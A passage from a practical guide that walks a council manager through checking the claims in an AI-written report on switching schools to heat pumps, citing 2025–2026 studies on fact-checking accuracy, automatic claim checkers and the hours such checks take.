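Claim-by-claim checks are particularly bad at catching true events arranged to imply false causes. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* by rearranging events in summaries of books and television episodes. Four methods that judge sentences or facts separately scored between 50 and 57, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best model that read the whole text scored 64. Newer models may do better, but the manager should still put the main events on a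 dated timeline and reread the whole argument.

The assistant can also list what a good report on this question would cover, again without seeing the report. Comparing the list with the report might show, for example, that the report never mentions maintenance costs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) similarly proposes checking whether AI answers include the relevant facts, as well as whether their claims are correct.

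### Getting a second answer

A colleague researches the 20 decisive claims, each reworded as a question, such as "How much did heating cost at the pilot school in each of the last two years?" The colleague uses the assistant in a new session and doesn't see the report's figures or the manager's answers.

Two people who know the subject may still both be wrong. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, and included 143 claims with known answers, of which 120 were false. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the false claims.

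The same specialists then reviewed an AI checker's verdicts and reasons. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, although the AI checker was right only about 73% of the time. After two more rounds with better AI checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the specialists kept their correct answer on 19 of the 23 claims that a specialist had judged correctly and the AI checker had not.

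This result is much better than those of most experiments with AI verdicts. The manager can't count on doing as well, because the specialists knew their subjects, had already committed to an answer and saw the same claims several times. But the result suggests a reasonable order of work, in which the manager and the colleague both record their answers before asking the assistant for its verdicts, then look again at any claim where its verdict differs from theirs.

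### Using software on the remaining claims

Nobody has checked the remaining 120 claims, but the manager can run an automatic checker on them. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their own commercial product on a public set of 29,320 claims, each with a source document, and it scored as well as the best published system. The following tests from 2026 differ too much to rank the checkers, but they give an idea of current accuracy.

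| Checker | What it judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore (Hobbs and Hinson) | Claims against a supplied document | 79.5% (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 (Huang and colleagues) | Sentences in AI research reports, using web searches | 87.2% |
| FactReview (Yue and colleagues) | Claims in research papers, with four possible verdicts | 79.2% |
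| Six language models (Niwa and colleagues) | Claims against a web page, with three possible verdicts | 64.8% to 74.6% |

GauntletScore accepted 82% of supported claims and flagged 77% of unsupported ones. Suppose that 6 of the 120 remaining claims are false. A checker with those rates would flag about 25 claims, only about 5 of them false, and would miss one or two false claims. The manager should look at every flagged claim but shouldn't record the others as verified.

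### Recording what is unverified and deciding

The manager sorts the claims into supported, contradicted, unverified and unchecked. They record the source and searches behind each verdict, and note which claims only the software has reviewed, so nobody later reuses those as established facts.

An unverified claim may well be true. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a cautious program that confirmed 85 numbers, and people agreed with it on 78. But people could also trace most of the numbers it hadn't confirmed (57% in one sample and 72% in another).

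If a decisive claim is "unverified", though, that is reason enough to wait. The report cites a letter from the electricity company saying that the schools' supply can cope with heat pumps, but neither the manager nor the colleague can find the letter. The manager can ask the company directly.

The manager decides whether to accept the recommendation without asking the assistant. The payback period is longer than the limit they set at the start, so they reject the recommendation and ask for a second winter of weather-adjusted data from the pilot school.

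### How long it takes

| Task | Assumption | Working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report and complete the list of claims | 1 hour of reading, then 30 seconds per claim | 2.7 |
| Choose the decisive claims and investigate rival explanations | A guess | 3 |
| Check the decisive claims | 20 claims, 20 minutes each, two people | 13.3 |
| Check the random sample | 60 claims, 4 minutes each | 4 |
| Check the claims that the software flags | 25 claims, 4 minutes each | 1.7 |
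| Compare answers, write the record and decide | A guess | 3 |
| **Total** | | **About 28** |

The four-minute figure comes from *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), in which 22 people with checking tools took an average of 24.3 minutes to reach six verdicts about an article. The 20-minute figure for a decisive claim is another guess, and may be far too low for technical subjects. Huang and colleagues found that a difficult claim could take hours to check. At two hours per person for each decisive claim, the total would be about 94 hours.

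Better tools could reduce the time. Reviewers who used FactReview took 24.8 minutes per paper and found 9.4 known problems, compared with 95.6 minutes and 5.6 problems without help. But the list of known problems started from claims that FactReview's software had extracted, which may have favoured the tool. The reviewers also saw its verdicts, and in other experiments AI verdicts made people worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

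### Where the procedure stops working

Checking 100 reports a week at 28 hours each would take about 70 full-time staff. The council could fully check a random tenth of them, which would show how reliable the system is on average, but most of the errors would be in the reports it didn't check. Checking also takes longer when the recommendation depends on more of the claims. If it depended on all 200, two people would need about 133 hours to check them individually, and they would still have to judge whether the claims fit together.

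Some errors would get through however many hours the council spent checking. If the contractor who ran the pilot misread the meter, the manager and the colleague would both find the wrong figure in the same genuine document. They could also make the same mistake because neither knows enough about heating.

Suppose the saving had been real, but the pilot school had large modern radiators and the other 12 schools have small old ones. Heat pumps usually work best with cooler water than gas boilers supply, so the old radiators might not keep the classrooms warm. Every claim in the report could be true and every source genuine, yet two people without engineering knowledge might never think to ask about radiators. The assistant might raise the question, but the manager can't know what it has left out. An hour with a heating engineer would probably be more useful than the last 15 random checks,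 which take about as long.
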